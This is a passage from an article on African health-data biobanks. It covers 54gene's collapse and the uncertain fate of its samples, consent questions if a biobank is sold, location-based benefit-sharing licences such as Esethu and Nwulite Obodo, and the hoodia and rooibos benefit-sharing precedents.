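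Investors then put in more money at a much lower price. The company's valuation fell from $170 million to $50 million, and its staff from over 300 to 39 in two months, according to anonymous sources in TechCabal's *Inside 54gene’s series of debacles*. Ene-Obong left as chief executive in October 2022. Two successors followed within a year, and one of them sued the company. The second, Ron Chiarello, confirmed that the company had begun to wind down in July 2023 because it "could not continue to operate financially".

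Accounts of the collapse differ on who was to blame, and Ene-Obong declined to discuss his departure in detail. The failure was commercial, and none of the explanations TechCabal reports involves patients refusing consent or a regulator objecting. Research ethics committees are not set up to predict commercial failures, but they can ask what will happen to the samples if a company fails.

### The samples and data since 2023

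In September 2023, people familiar with the closure told TechCabal that 54gene was looking for buyers for its assets, including the biobank. It is unclear whether anyone bought the samples, where they are now, or how many there were. The company had aimed for 40,000 by the end of 2019 and 200,000 by the end of 2020.

A small part of the data is stored more safely, in a European archive. 54gene's non-profit arm ran a project to study the genomes of 100,000 Nigerians, and Ene-Obong said at one point that it had finished sequencing more than 60% of its samples, according to Research Professional News' *With 60 per cent of samples sequenced, project hopes to hit target*. Joshi, Biddanda and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-genome sequencing across 449 samples spanning 47 ethnolinguistic groups*, published genomes from 449 of the participants and reported previously unknown variants, some medically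 relevant. The archive has held these genomes since February 2023, five months before the company began to close. Researchers must apply to a committee, describe their project and use the data only for non-commercial research, according to the terms in *Whole-genome sequencing data for 449 Nigerian individuals* (2023).

The 449 genomes are therefore still useful to science, but those terms bar companies from using them to develop drugs. For everyone else, the promise that patients could withdraw at any time has become doubtful. The company's website was offline by September 2023. A woman who gave blood in Kano in 2020 would have to find out who holds her sample before asking for it back, and her hospital may not know.

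A sale would also raise a question about consent, because donors agreed to let 54gene use their samples and a buyer might have different plans, such as selling data to the insurers that Ene-Obong had turned away. Broad consent usually covers new studies but not necessarily a new owner. A consent form could address this by naming a public institution to take over the samples if the company closes and by requiring an ethics committee to approve any sale. The company would also have to set money aside for freezers, because creditors have little reason to pay for storage.

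### Licences that charge outside users

A company's promise to share benefits can end if the company closes. Some African researchers have instead tried to write benefit sharing into dataset licences. The best-known examples, the Esethu and Nwulite Obodo licences, were designed for language data such as recorded speech, not health records.

Rajab and colleagues introduced the Esethu licence in 2025 with a collection of recordings by native speakers of isiXhosa, a South African language. African users get favourable terms, while commercial users from outside the continent pay, and the income is meant to fund more data collection in the community. Legal researchers at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose terms also depend on where users are. People in Africa and other developing regions can use and adapt the data if they give credit and share the results on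 the same terms. Users in richer countries have to agree to provide money or another benefit in return.

Both solve a problem that AfriMed-QA's licence does not solve. Charging by location lets an African start-up begin work immediately, without negotiating a commercial licence. But a foreign company can easily evade the location test if it can download the data through a local subsidiary.

It is unclear whether either licence has yet returned any money to a community, or whether anyone has applied one to patients' records. A licence sets out what users may do with a dataset, but it can't authorise a use that patients have not agreed to, so consent forms for health data would have to mention paying customers. Privacy law would still apply to every user, including those who paid.

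Sharing profits would also require deciding who should benefit from the money. New recordings plausibly benefit all isiXhosa speakers because they share a language, but the patients in BraTS-Africa have no such link. If a company paid $50,000 for scans of 5,000 people, dividing it equally would give each person $10, less the cost of finding them, and many glioma patients would have died by then. The same sum could pay for a digital archive at one of the hospitals, which would help later patients but not most of the people whose scans were used. Either choice is defensible if the consent form explains it beforehand.

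### Benefit-sharing that has paid out

The clearest southern African evidence on whether such money arrives comes from agreements over the use of plants. In 2003 the San, whose knowledge had led scientists to an appetite-suppressing succulent called hoodia, won a share of the payments and royalties that a South African research council expected from a slimming product. Unilever abandoned the product in 2008, and the San received very little. A later agreement on rooibos tea has paid more. Since 2019 the industry has owed San and Khoi communities a levy of 1.5% on the price paid to farmers, and the first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand.

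Rooibos was already selling when the parties signed, and the levy applies to sales, whether or not anyone makes a profit. Most medical AI start-ups are closer to hoodia. Promising a share of future profits costs a young company nothing, and often there are no profits, as with 54gene. Hospitals that supply data to such a company would do better to ask for part of the return at the start, as equipment, paid data staff or a fee for each record, and to treat any later royalty as a bonus.
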